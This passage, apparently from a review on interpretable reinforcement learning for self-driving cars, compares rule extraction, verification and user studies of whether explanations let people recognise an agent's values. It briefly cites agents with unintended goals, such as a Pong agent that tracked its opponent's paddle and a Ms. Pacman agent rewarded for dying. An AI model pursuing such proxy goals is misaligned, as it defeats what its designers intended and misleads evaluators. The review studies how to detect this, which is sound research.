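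Their solution keeps two versions of each question. The soft version multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. The other version, used for each decision, keeps only the feature with the largest weight and gives a yes or no. The program still calculates the nudges as if the answer had been gradual. In the researchers' example, the features are (2, 3), the weights are (2, 1) and the threshold is 1. The program drops the second feature and checks whether 2 × 2 − 1 is above zero, which is equivalent to checking whether the first feature is greater than 0.5.

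Each leaf contains a short formula instead of a fixed action, so the tree can produce any steering angle. A leaf with two features might calculate the angle from the car's heading and its distance from the lane's centre.

The table gives average rewards on the four driving tasks. A "direct tree" is one of these trees with two features per leaf. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Plain copy | Copy with DAgger | Direct tree | Mid-sized network | Largest network |
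|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a curving lane | −359.0 | 395.2 | 458.5 | 467.9 | 478.2 |
| Smooth traffic, one-lane ring | 123.2 | 121.5 | 121.9 | 121.8 | 121.7 |
| Smooth traffic, multi-lane ring | 503.2 | 1249.4 | 1280.4 | 1239.5 | 1011.9 |
| Smooth traffic, figure of eight | 831.1 | 1113.8 | 1088.6 | 1077.7 | 1104.3 |

The direct trees do about as well as the networks but have far fewer parameters. The lane-keeping tree has 16 leaves and 125 parameters, while the largest network has 69,377. Paleja and colleagues claim a 33 per cent improvement over networks on the multi-lane ring, but this figure seems to come from averaging three networks, one of which was tiny and scored 646. Against the mid-sized network, the improvement is about 3 per cent.

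The copied trees also did better than one might expect. A copy trained with DAgger beat the direct tree on the figure of eight, and even the plain copy did well on the one-lane ring. Drift evidently depends on how easily a small error grows, and errors grow faster in a bend than in a stream of traffic where the car only chooses its acceleration.

The worst result in the study came from a third approach, which trains a soft tree and makes its questions strict only at the end. On lane keeping, the tree scored 464.7 before this conversion and about −43,500 after it. A person reading the strict version would be studying a policy that couldn't drive, and couldn't have known this from the soft version's good score.

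None of the four tasks includes pedestrians crossing the road, and the rewards concern lane position and traffic flow. The trees show that a readable policy can drive well when a few measurements describe the situation. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that a formula for a steering angle may mean little to ordinary users, and as of 2022 they had planned but not yet done a study of whether people can follow the trees.

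### Rules from the smallest change

Another approach is to look for *counterfactuals*, which are changed versions of a situation in which the agent chooses a different action. The most informative counterfactual changes the situation as little as possible. For example, if an agent keeps its lane but would move left with the car in front five metres closer, we learn that its choice depends on the distance to that car.

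*Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) applies this to simulated highway driving. The car can change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. It earns reward for speed and loses reward for collisions, and it chooses its actions from four successive overhead images of the road.

Searching through images for small changes doesn't work well, because a few altered pixels can flip the network's decision without meaning anything to a person. So the researchers trained a second network, the *student*, to imitate the first from 24 numbers for the positions and speeds of the vehicles. They then looked for the changed situation that minimises

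λ × (student's output − desired output)² + distance from the original situation,

where λ sets how much it matters to reach the desired action compared with keeping the change small. Finally, they drew the changed situation as images and checked that the original network also chose the new action.

To get rules, they collected many such situations, converted them into *times to collision*, and fitted a decision tree. A time to collision is how long it would take to hit another vehicle if both kept their present speeds. They print two rules for one of their agents, which in plain notation are:

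```
move right if left < 7.34, forward < 5.96 and right < 9.64
move left  if left < 10.48, forward < 4.23 and right < 3.5
```

Counterfactuals are useful because ordinary traces seldom come near the point where an agent's decision changes. Suppose a car leaves its lane when the vehicle ahead is less than 5 seconds away. If the recordings contain gaps of 8 seconds or more, where it stayed, and one gap of 2 seconds, where it moved, every threshold between 2 and 8 seconds fits them equally well. Two counterfactuals, at 4.9 and 5.1 seconds, would show that the threshold lies between those values. Thresholds help reveal a value order because they mark where one consideration begins to outweigh another. With Agent B, the hypothetical car that never brakes harder than 2 m/s², one could search for the nearest situation in which it brakes harder. The search would find none, however close the pedestrian,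 and that would be a strong hint about its priorities.

The printed rules are less convincing than the argument for them. If the times are 5 seconds on the left, 4 ahead and 3 on the right, both rules apply and they give opposite moves. A decision tree can't give two answers for the same input, so the researchers must have dropped some conditions when they wrote the rules out. They do say that the rules are a considerable simplification.

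The first rule also sets no minimum time to collision for the right-hand lane, so it recommends moving right even when a vehicle there is half a second from a collision. A careful driver's rule would include such a minimum. It may be missing because the search mostly produced situations with other vehicles close by, so the tree needed no threshold between "close" and "too close". Samadi and colleagues do not report the rules' fidelity, so we can't tell whether the agent drives this way or the rules misdescribe it.

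The search finds the smallest change that alters the student's action, but a much smaller one might be enough for the original network. The final check only establishes that the original takes the new action too. On the highway, 87 to 97 per cent of the counterfactuals passed this check when λ was 0.99, which tolerates large changes, but only 22 to 48 per cent passed when λ was 0.1, which favours smaller changes. So the student's thresholds often differ from the original's, and this method depends mostly on the thresholds.

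### Rules with formulas

The rules for the 2023 car could output only slow or fast moves, whereas a real car chooses a steering angle and a braking force from a continuous range. The conditions for its actions also often combine measurements. For example, "Brake if the gap is shorter than the distance you cover in two seconds" depends on both gap and speed. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate this rule with a series of tests, such as whether the speed is above 10 and the gap below 20, then whether the speed is above 12 and the gap below 24. *Oblique* rules allow a weighted sum of features in the condition, so they can express the same rule with one test.

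*ORCAID* learns such rules from a trained network. It records the network's driving, groups similar situations together and samples each group equally often, with a little random variation. This keeps the most common situations from dominating, which helps when studying values because conflicts between values are usually rare. The groups still contain only situations the agent visited or nearly visited. The method then grows an oblique tree with a formula in each leaf, merges neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both almost as well, and improves the result with DAgger.

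None of the nine test problems involves traffic. The closest is Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. *ORCAID* reproduces the network's performance there with two rules. If any of three conditions holds, the first rule sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4, where x is position. Otherwise, the second sets it to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where v is velocity. The researchers count the model's size as 16, including the numbers in the conditions and formulas and each use of a condition.

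The usual definition of fidelity doesn't suit continuous actions, because two steering angles are almost never exactly equal. The researchers instead average the squared difference between the two agents' actions, but a large error in one dangerous situation can have little effect on the average when thousands of other errors are tiny. They also found that, because of drift, a smaller average error doesn't always mean better performance.

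Six language models, not people, judged whether the rules were understandable, scoring them from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. On Mountain Car, they gave *ORCAID* an average of 4.3 and an ordinary tree 2.1. The researchers accept that they still need to check these scores against human judgement. A short rule that contains a weighted sum may also be harder to read than its length suggests. Few people could tell from "0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9", for example, when the car would begin to brake.

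### Networks that become logic programs

ILASP, the rule learner used in the 2023 study, needs a list of permitted conditions in advance. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) avoids this by training a neural network structured as a set of rules. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a logical "or" over several "ands", which is how several if-then rules for the same action combine. One layer of the network behaves like "and" and the next like "or". The network starts out flexible and becomes more strictly logical during training.

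After training, a program removes connections that make no difference, sets each remaining weight to 6 or −6, and writes out the result. If the policy always chooses the same action in a given situation, the output is an answer set program, the same kind of program as the 2023 car's rules. If it chooses at random between actions, the output is a related kind of program that includes probabilities.

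In one test, an agent had to pass through three doors in a corridor. Of 32 training runs, 26 produced a network that could do it, and 25 of those networks were converted into working answer set programs. The rules were short, such as "go forward if there is a wall at the top right of the agent's view".

The task closest to driving was a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger on a small grid. Baugh and colleagues couldn't get their network to learn this by trial and error, so they trained it to imitate an ordinary network. After conversion, it failed to complete the task from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting situations. Its only input was a single number encoding the whole situation, which probably made concise rules hard to find.

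The one failure among the 26 corridor runs shows how conversion can change a policy. One action depended on three considerations with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one situation, only the second supported the action, and the other two outweighed it. Conversion gave all three a weight of 6 and joined them with "or", so the second was enough by itself to trigger the action, and the program recommended two actions at once.

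This seems a serious problem for anyone interested in values. If an agent gives a pedestrian more weight than comfort, that priority may exist only in the difference between the weights, which conversion erases. A logic program can express priorities in other ways, but the network would have to learn them in that form.

A program can also be converted back into a network, an advantage the other methods here don't offer. The researchers changed the corridor task so that the agent had to operate the goal instead of walking onto it, then edited the program by hand and converted it back into a network. The new network succeeded without retraining, while an ordinary network trained on the old task failed. An evaluator who found that a car's rules ignored obstacles could in principle add the missing condition and put the corrected policy back in the car.

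### Tracing a decision to past mistakes

Rules describe what an agent does without explaining how it came to do it. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traces a car's decisions to the bad experiences in its training. The agent drives in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, around a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Like the grid car, it learns with a table, but it represents a situation with only seven features.

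The researchers logged every change to the table during training, so they could replay the training exactly or with parts left out. In one replay, they skipped every update that involved a collision, leaving the road, failing to yield or a similar event. In another, they kept those updates but removed the penalties. After the last stage of training, the original agent completed the loop from 33 of 40 starting positions, while neither altered agent completed it from any of them.

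That comparison isn't quite fair, because the skipped updates made up about 22 per cent of the final stage and the researchers didn't try removing the same number of ordinary updates. The pedestrian stage is more informative. In that stage, the original agent succeeded from 34 of 40 starts, the agent without the bad experiences from 32, and the agent without the penalties from only 10. The last agent presumably did worst because it kept the bad experiences but learned from them only that its actions had made progress along the route.

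To explain individual decisions, the researchers looked for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for each choice. They examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of the altered agents failed. In 46 of them, removing such a group or its penalties made the original agent choose the failing agent's action, and the median group contained one event. In one case, the original agent braked and steered left at a junction instead of accelerating straight ahead, an action it preferred by 6.14 points. Without training episode 435, in which going straight had taken it off the road, it would have preferred going straight by 1.49 points.

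This is unusually direct evidence about a cause, but it has limits. Many choices in the full task were close to ties, with a median gap of only 0.009 between the best two actions, so a small change may have been enough to alter them. The situations in question lay on the failing agents' routes, and the agent itself rarely reached them. Exact replay also works only with a table, while most driving agents use neural networks.

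The method also relies on the designers' judgment of what counts as bad. Failing to yield to a pedestrian carries a penalty of 1, the same as touching the edge of the lane. Tracing a decision to one of these events shows that the agent learned from the event, but not whether it gives the event the right weight.

### What a solver can prove

People who read a set of rules usually check a few situations that occur to them, as one can do by hand with the 2023 car. Verification covers every situation. The user states a property that should always hold, and a solver looks for a counterexample, which is a situation where the rules violate that property. If the solver can show that none exists, the property is proved for those rules.

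For example, one might want the 2023 car's rules never to recommend moving towards a pedestrian in the next cell. Adding these lines to the rules, along with the list of allowed distances, turns this into a question for an answer set solver:

```
1 { goal_pos(down, D) : distance(D) } 1.
ped_pos(down, 1).
:- not move_slow(down), not move_fast(down).
```

The first line lets the solver place the goal at any one distance. The second puts a pedestrian in the next cell, and the third discards every case in which the rules recommend no move in that direction, so any case that remains is a counterexample. With the rules as printed, the solver would return every goal distance except two cells. The 2023 researchers defend the one-cell case, and rule 3 produces all the others.

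A solver can check trees in much the same way. For each route to a leaf, it checks whether any situation could both follow that route and meet the forbidden condition. Paleja and colleagues cite work showing that checking certain properties of a tree takes time proportional to the tree's size, while the corresponding problem for neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

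Properties can also express a priority between values. To test whether safety outranks comfort, a property could require the car to brake hard enough to stop before reaching a pedestrian whenever it can do so by braking at 6 m/s² or less. Given a tree for Agent B, a solver could find the case of the pedestrian 15 metres ahead without the tester having to think of that distance. The tester would still have to think of braking, because a solver searches every situation but checks only the property it is given.

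### Whose behaviour the proof covers

If the original network still drives the car, a proof about the extracted rules applies to the car's behavior only in situations where the network and the rules agree, and nobody has proved which situations those are.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained simulated drones to find targets together on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, then copied each drone's network into a decision tree with 97.9 per cent fidelity. They checked 18 properties of the trees with PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a model. The trees satisfied 16, including all five about safety. For a team of five drones, PRISM calculated a 0.3 per cent chance of a collision during a mission, below the limit of 1 per cent.

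They then derived how dangerous the networks could be, given what PRISM had calculated for the trees:

collision risk of the network ≤ collision risk of the tree + H × ε,

where H is the number of steps in a mission and ε is the rate of disagreement. The reasoning is that any one disagreement could lead to a collision. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1 per cent, the right-hand side is about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal say themselves.

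The total would fall below the 1 per cent limit only if the drones' trees disagreed with the networks in no more than about one decision in 28,600. By the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, confirming this rate would take about 86,000 sampled decisions without a disagreement, and the study used 20,000.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks themselves for 10,000 missions and found collisions in 0.2 per cent, close to the trees' figure. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, which helps explain why the safety figures matched so well.

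But the simulation would have been evidence about the networks even without an extracted tree. The proof adds knowledge of the trees, which is most useful if the trees fly the drones. Likewise, if the extracted rules drive a car, a property proved for them holds for every choice the car makes, and their fidelity to the original network matters only as a way of getting a good driver. The car may drive worse, however. Paleja and colleagues' results suggest that the loss in performance can be small on simple tasks, but the 2023 car, which hit an obstacle every three trips when its rules drove, shows that it can also be very large.

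Even then, the proof depends on its assumptions. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the rules will respond as if the road were empty. Proving a property of a whole journey also requires a model of how everyone else moves, and such models are approximate. In the drone study, Farooq and Iqbal estimate the other drones' behaviour from 1,000 simulated missions, and their model includes occasional random actions by each tree to reflect uncertainty. They don't claim that their figures are guaranteed upper limits.

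They claim that the risk for seven drones would stay well below 1 per cent even if every estimate were off by the largest error they found, but their own numbers don't support this. They put the possible extra error at 21 pairs of drones times 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 points. Added to the calculated risk of 0.41 per cent, this gives about 2.1 per cent, twice the limit. The simulations suggest that the true risk is much lower, but this evidence again comes from testing, not proof.

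### When a tree is too big to read

At a depth of 15, each drone's tree had about 1,800 questions. The number of questions can grow very quickly as a tree gets deeper, while fidelity improves more and more slowly:

| Maximum depth | Fidelity | Questions in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | at most 1,023 |
| 12 | 95.4% | at most 4,095 |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 |

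(The limits for depths 10 and 12 follow from the shape of a tree. Farooq and Iqbal give actual counts only for the two deeper ones.)

Whether 1,800 questions are too many depends on what the reader wants to know. Anyone can find out why a drone turned left at a particular moment by following a single route through the tree, with at most 15 questions. To find out how the drone generally balances speed against keeping its distance, they would have to compare some 1,800 routes, and an answer about one route may not hold for the next. So a large tree can explain individual decisions while hardly explaining the overall policy, including its value order.

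The sources don't establish a size at which a tree becomes unreadable. Sixteen leaves fit on a page and seem manageable. Hundreds probably aren't, though this also depends on the features. The distance to a pedestrian is easier to keep in mind than a drone's recent "movement entropy". Better features also allow smaller trees. A tree that used the drones' raw observations reached only 78.2 per cent fidelity, and features that the researchers designed by hand raised this by 19.7 points at the same depth.

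Farooq and Iqbal suggest reading only the parts of the tree that lead to possible collisions, which come to between 8 and 15 questions. Another option is to use a solver to check whether a tree of any size ever outputs a move towards a pedestrian. Any counterexample is a single situation, which is short enough for a person to understand. This suits an evaluator who already suspects a fault better than one who doesn't know what to check for and would have to notice something odd while reading, as the researchers did with the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle.

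### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Reported agreement | Size in an example | Tested on an order of values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILP rules for the 2023 car | Recorded traces and a vocabulary | Logical rules | 70% of examples covered | 3 rules | Yes, one order of three values |
| Copied tree (Farooq and Iqbal) | A policy that answers in any situation | Yes-or-no questions | 97.9% | About 1,800 questions | No |
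| Directly trained tree (Paleja and colleagues) | A simulator and a reward | Questions with short formulas | Not applicable, as the tree drives | 16 leaves, 125 numbers | No |
| Counterfactual rules (Samadi and colleagues) | A policy, a student network and readable features | If-then rules | None for the rules | 2 rules printed | No |
| *ORCAID* | A policy that answers in any situation | Rules with formulas | Average squared error | 2 rules, size 16 | No |
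| Neural DNF-MT (Baugh and colleagues) | A special network, trained or taught | Logic program | 25 of 26 successful corridor networks converted | A few rules | No |
| *D'BEAST* | A full training log and a table | Past events behind a decision | 46 of 47 decisions reproduced | Usually 1 event | No, only safety and task events |

The agreement figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. As the last column shows, the 2023 study is the only one here that started from an agent with a stated order of values, but it has the weakest evidence that its rules match the agent.

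The technical obstacles to combining the two seem small. Researchers can query a simulated car on a grid for its action in any situation, so they could use DAgger to copy its behavior into a decision tree, give extra weight to situations where its values conflict, and use a solver to check the tree against the intended order of values. It would also help to train several cars with different orders and test whether a reader or a solver could identify each car's order from its tree.

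## Do explanations help people judge whether an agent is aligned?

A solver can check a set of rules without knowing what they are for, but a person who reads them may draw the wrong conclusion. To measure how often people get it right, researchers can show them an explanation, ask what the agent is trying to achieve, and compare their answers with the known reward the agent learned from.

### Understanding a reward function

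Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, planned an experiment on six ways of explaining a robot's reward function when it is a weighted sum of features, like the grid car's. Three of them describe the reward by listing every feature with its weight, listing only the most important features, or merging features into a few broader concepts, called *abstractions*. The other three show behaviour through the best and worst routes, a selection of important moments, or a breakdown of what each feature contributes to the value of an action.

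They also proposed four measures of understanding. People describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick its features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several routes, or demonstrate the best route themselves. For the two measures that ask about features, the score is

(items in both the person's answer and the robot's reward) ÷ (items in at least one of them),

where an item is either a feature or a comparison between two features. Suppose a car gives most weight to safety, then comfort, then time. That makes six items, three features and three comparisons. Someone who names only safety and time, and ranks safety higher, gets three of the six and scores 0.5. A demonstrated route is scored by its reward, so one that earns 7 points where the best earns 10 gets 0.7.

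Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of the reward to work better in simple settings and examples of behaviour to work better in complex ones. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), people understood the reward less well and found the task more tiring as the number of features grew. But showing them the reward directly worked well however many features it had. Abstractions were second best and took less effort when there were many features. Both methods describe the reward, so the results don't seem to support the prediction about complex settings, at least where the complexity comes from the number of features.

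The pair then checked the measures themselves in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (2023). Sanneman (2023) reports in *Transparent Value Alignment* that the measures fall into two groups. *Feature alignment* is how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's, and *policy alignment* is how closely their choices of action match. A person can have either without the other. For example, someone could memorise the grid car's weights without realising that it never hits anyone. Someone else could correctly predict that it avoids both pedestrians and bumps without knowing which it prioritises.

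More complete explanations also took people more effort to use, and Sanneman and Tucker (2024) have since looked for ways to automatically generate abstractions that balance completeness and effort. All this work helps people understand an agent's reward, but the agent may not have learned to do what the reward was meant to encourage. Although the Pong agent's reward was clear, nobody could have learned from it that the agent was following its opponent's paddle.

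A reward that a neural network has learned from human behaviour can't be shown as a short list of weights. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) instead shows part of a journey next to an alternative from the same starting point, with the average reward for each. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight ahead scores 4 and one that swerves towards the next lane scores 2, so a reader might guess that the reward discourages swerving.

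Wehner and colleagues ran their experiment without human participants, in a simulated burning building where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. They trained a second neural network on 800 such pairs, described by 46 handmade features, and had it predict the rewards of new ones. The correlation between its predictions and the true rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36 per cent of the variation. This suggests that the pairs contain useful information about the reward, but doesn't show that people would find it. Keeping the examples short hardly helped the network, for example, but it may help people more because they can keep only a few features in mind at once. Wehner and colleagues call for a study with human participants.

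### What a highway agent prefers

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested how well people understood simulated cars on a highway. They trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes of each agent, then said which of two behaviours the agent prioritised.

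The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. The first showed what the agent did alongside what happened when they forced it to take its second-best action and then let it follow its own policy for seven steps. The second used bars to show how much of each reward the agent expected from its chosen action, and the third combined the two. In the first experiment, each of the 115 participants saw either one kind of explanation or, in the control group, only the scenes. In the second, 49 people saw all three kinds. Participants rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale.

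| What people saw | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment | Satisfaction, first | Satisfaction, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | – | 5.4 | – |
| Outcome of the other action | 42% | 40% | 4.9 | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Both | 64% | 63% | 5.29 | 5.04 |

The combination clearly did best in both experiments. But satisfaction didn't differ significantly between groups, and the group that understood least gave the highest rating. When Amitai and colleagues asked the people in the second experiment to rank the explanations, 26 of the 49 put the combination last, and one of them found it too confusing. A combination also did best in an earlier experiment with 124 people, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). According to Amitai and colleagues, only people who saw both reward bars and a map of what the agent was attending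 to understood the agent significantly better than the control group.

Some of the improvement in the highway results may come from extra reward bars. People who saw both explanations got bars for the rejected action as well as the chosen one, while those who saw only bars got them just for the chosen action. It's also unclear how well people would have done by guessing. If every question had two possible answers, like the sample question, guessing would be right half the time, and every group except the one that saw both explanations would have scored below chance. But Amitai and colleagues describe the single explanations as better than guessing, which makes sense only if there were more than two possible answers.

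The experiment also left out safety, the value that matters most here. All three agents had the same collision penalty of 3, compared with a reward of 8 for their favourite behaviour, and there was no bar for collisions. Participants therefore could not find out how the agents weighed a crash against a fast trip, and they were not asked about it.

### Recognising a bad goal

Many studies test whether people can predict an agent's next action. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), for example, people watched eight-second clips of a highway car and chose its next actions from five options, first without an explanation and then with one. Predicting actions is a useful skill, but in ordinary traffic someone could predict every move of Agents A and B, the two hypothetical cars with opposite priorities, without noticing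 that their priorities differ.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, instead asked people to identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as soon as possible. One hundred people from North America and the UK each answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. For each question, they chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The last two columns combine the answers "confident" and "very confident".

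| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Map of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

People were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38 per cent of those were correct. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not predict their accuracy either.

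The agent whose goal was to lose a life is the closest thing in the study to a misaligned agent. Even with the video, people identified its goal in only 45 of 100 answers, and in 49 they thought it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. People who saw the reward forecast did slightly better, at 50.5 per cent, but probably because this was the only agent with negative expected rewards. On the other three goals, they averaged about 30 per cent, close to chance. People who saw the influence map most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots.

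The best explanation was a recording of the agent playing. Scenes alone did worst in the highway study, perhaps because the driving styles were harder to tell apart than the goals in Ms. Pacman. Towers and colleagues had no group without explanations, so we can't say how much any of the four explanations helped. They also acknowledge that some people found the survey confusing and that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals poorly.

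The choice of examples matters outside games too. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a similar test for language models, in which people used sample responses to choose the model's training objective from four options. They were right 39.9 per cent of the time with samples from the paper's method and 25.5 per cent with samples from a random baseline, when guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

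### Checking rules by reading them

Researchers often claim, without testing it, that logical rules are readable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that called one type of logical rule interpretable. None had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 people, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal logic. Each person saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, where a blue team had to fetch a flag and avoid red players. Each case came with a set of rules for the blue team's movements, written as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. People had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win and, if not, whether some plans could lose or no plan was possible.

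On average, people were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50 per cent on average. Most answers were right for valid rules but wrong for rules that allowed the blue team to lose. The format made no significant difference, although people preferred the English text. People familiar with logic did somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

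Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. The same habit would lead readers to miss the problem with the 2023 car's rule 3. A reader who pictures the car driving slowly along an empty road will see nothing wrong, because the problem appears only when a pedestrian is in the next cell.

This is probably the closest existing test of what the 2023 study's rules were meant to do, but the rule sets did not come from a trained agent, and the game involved no moral priorities. There appears to be no published experiment in which people read rules extracted from an agent and judged how it ranks moral values, though one may exist. For now, the claim that such rules let people check value alignment depends on researchers' own readings of them.

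The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Three values can be ranked in four ways if achievement is never first, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The researchers would need streets on which each ranking makes the car behave differently. On the street in the workshop paper, swapping safety and comfort did not change the car's behaviour.

### Why trust is the wrong measure

Many studies ask whether an explanation makes people trust an agent more. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) aims to test whether explanations help people find the causes of an agent's failures, but it also predicts that explanations will increase their trust in the agent. An explanation that reveals a serious fault should make people trust the agent less.

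In a hypothetical example, an evaluator sees 100 aligned and 100 misaligned agents and decides which to accept, first without explanations, then with reassuring explanations, and then with explanations that reveal faults.

| Explanation | Aligned agents accepted | Misaligned agents accepted | Overall acceptance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 30% | 120 of 200 |
| Reassuring | 80 | 60 | 70% | 120 of 200 |
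| Revealing | 55 | 5 | 30% | 150 of 200 |

The reassuring explanation raises acceptance by 40 agents in each group, so the evaluator makes exactly as many correct decisions as before. It would still look like a great success in a study of trust, because overall acceptance more than doubles. The revealing explanation leads to 30 more correct decisions, but a study that measured only overall acceptance would find no effect.

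The share of correct decisions can also mislead if nearly all the agents are aligned. Suppose that only 5 of 100 agents are misaligned and acceptance rates stay the same. Without an explanation, the evaluator accepts 38 aligned agents and rejects 4 misaligned ones, for 42 correct decisions. With the reassuring explanation, the total rises to 78, but the evaluator accepts 3 of the 5 misaligned agents instead of 1. A study should therefore include many misaligned agents and report acceptance separately for each group.

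People's beliefs about a car are a better measure of whether explanations help than their trust in it. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), US residents watched videos of a self-driving car behaving unusually in three situations. One group read an explanation based on concepts the car's software used, and the other read only that the car had learned from human drivers. Both groups then rated how much they agreed with a mistaken account of what the car was doing. The explanations improved people's understanding. It was sensible to give the control group some text too, because people might otherwise have responded to the mere presence of an explanation. But correcting a mistaken belief about one manoeuvre is easier than noticing that a car has the wrong priorities.

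### Following bad explanations

*Over-reliance* means accepting an agent's advice or behaviour when one should have rejected it. The best evidence that an explanation can cause it is still Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, in which far more people trusted a bad program after reading a misleading explanation than after reading the program itself. In the capture-the-flag study, Siu and colleagues found that participants tended to approve unsafe rules, even though they were paid extra for every correct answer. But every participant saw rules, so the study doesn't show whether seeing them made people more willing to approve.

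*The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023) found that people followed incorrect advice more often with some kinds of explanation than with others. Some people also strongly preferred a kind that most others did not.

A later experiment suggests that it is a mistake to simply give everyone the explanation format they like. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people guided a self-driving car through a simulated city. The car suggested turns, some of them wrong, and gave its reasons as text, a decision tree or a map of important features. People spotted significantly more of the wrong suggestions when the system balanced the format they preferred against the one that helped them perform well than when it followed their preferences alone or didn't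 adapt to them.

This experiment comes closer than other recent ones to asking people to catch a faulty driving agent, though a wrong turn is a much simpler fault than a wrong ranking of values. The researchers warned people beforehand that reasons could be bad, giving the example of a car that suggests turning left because of the radio station. We can't tell how much the warning helped, since everyone received it.

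Siu and colleagues suggest other remedies, which they have not yet tested. People could choose the valid set of rules from several, so that they can't simply approve the one they are shown. They could also see example runs alongside the rules, or practise finding cases that break a rule, as auditors do in training. The highway results suggest that example runs would help, because people there did best when they saw both numbers and outcomes.

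### Engineers, assessors, passengers and people outside the car

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public answering online surveys, so the results may not carry over to professionals. Different people also need different things from an explanation. Sanneman's thesis includes a framework for working out what a user needs to know, based on their role and situation. Nobody seems to have applied this kind of analysis to everyone affected by a self-driving car, so the following is partly judgement.

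Engineers need to know what to change. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this with a measure of whether a reward function matches a person's preferences, which engineers can use before training an agent. A test of explanations for engineers should check whether engineers can use them to repair the fault. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) takes this approach with a robot arm that has learned an incomplete reward. In one condition, people watch the arm move before showing it what to do. In another, the robot names the features it is unsure about. The researchers then train a new reward on each person's demonstrations and measure how well the arm's choices score under the correct reward.

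Safety assessors need claims that hold for every situation the car may meet, with known error rates. They also need to ask their own questions, because the manufacturer that supplies the explanation wants approval. A decision tree that a solver can check may suit them even if it is too long for a person to read.

Passengers need answers quickly. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) lists reasons someone might want an explanation, such as to learn what the car will do next, why it didn't do something else, or what they missed when it surprised them. Three rules about distances in cells would be little use for any of these, but "I slowed down because someone was about to cross" might be enough.

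A pedestrian at the kerb also needs to know what the car will do next, but can't see the passenger's screen and has perhaps two seconds to decide whether to cross. A light, or slowing down early and clearly, will help more than any account of the car's values. People outside the car have an interest in its values too, since they bear much of the risk without having chosen to ride in it. In practice they have to rely on assessors to examine those values, so it is more important to find out whether assessors can recognise a misaligned agent from its rules.

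## Should ethical rules be built in instead of extracted afterwards?

An assessor who reads extracted rules has to infer what a car prioritises from what it does, and the rules may misdescribe the car. Some researchers instead write the norms down before the agent drives. A program then uses the norms to restrict the agent's actions, and the explanation comes from the same norms. This avoids Rudin's objection to post hoc explanation, but only for the behaviour that the norms control, and designs differ a lot in how much behaviour they control this way.

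### A taxi in a hurricane

*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) describes a program that checks each action of a reinforcement learning agent against written norms. The agent drives a taxi through a small maze, carrying a passenger from one point to another. Rain can turn into a hurricane, and the map includes a shelter and a home.

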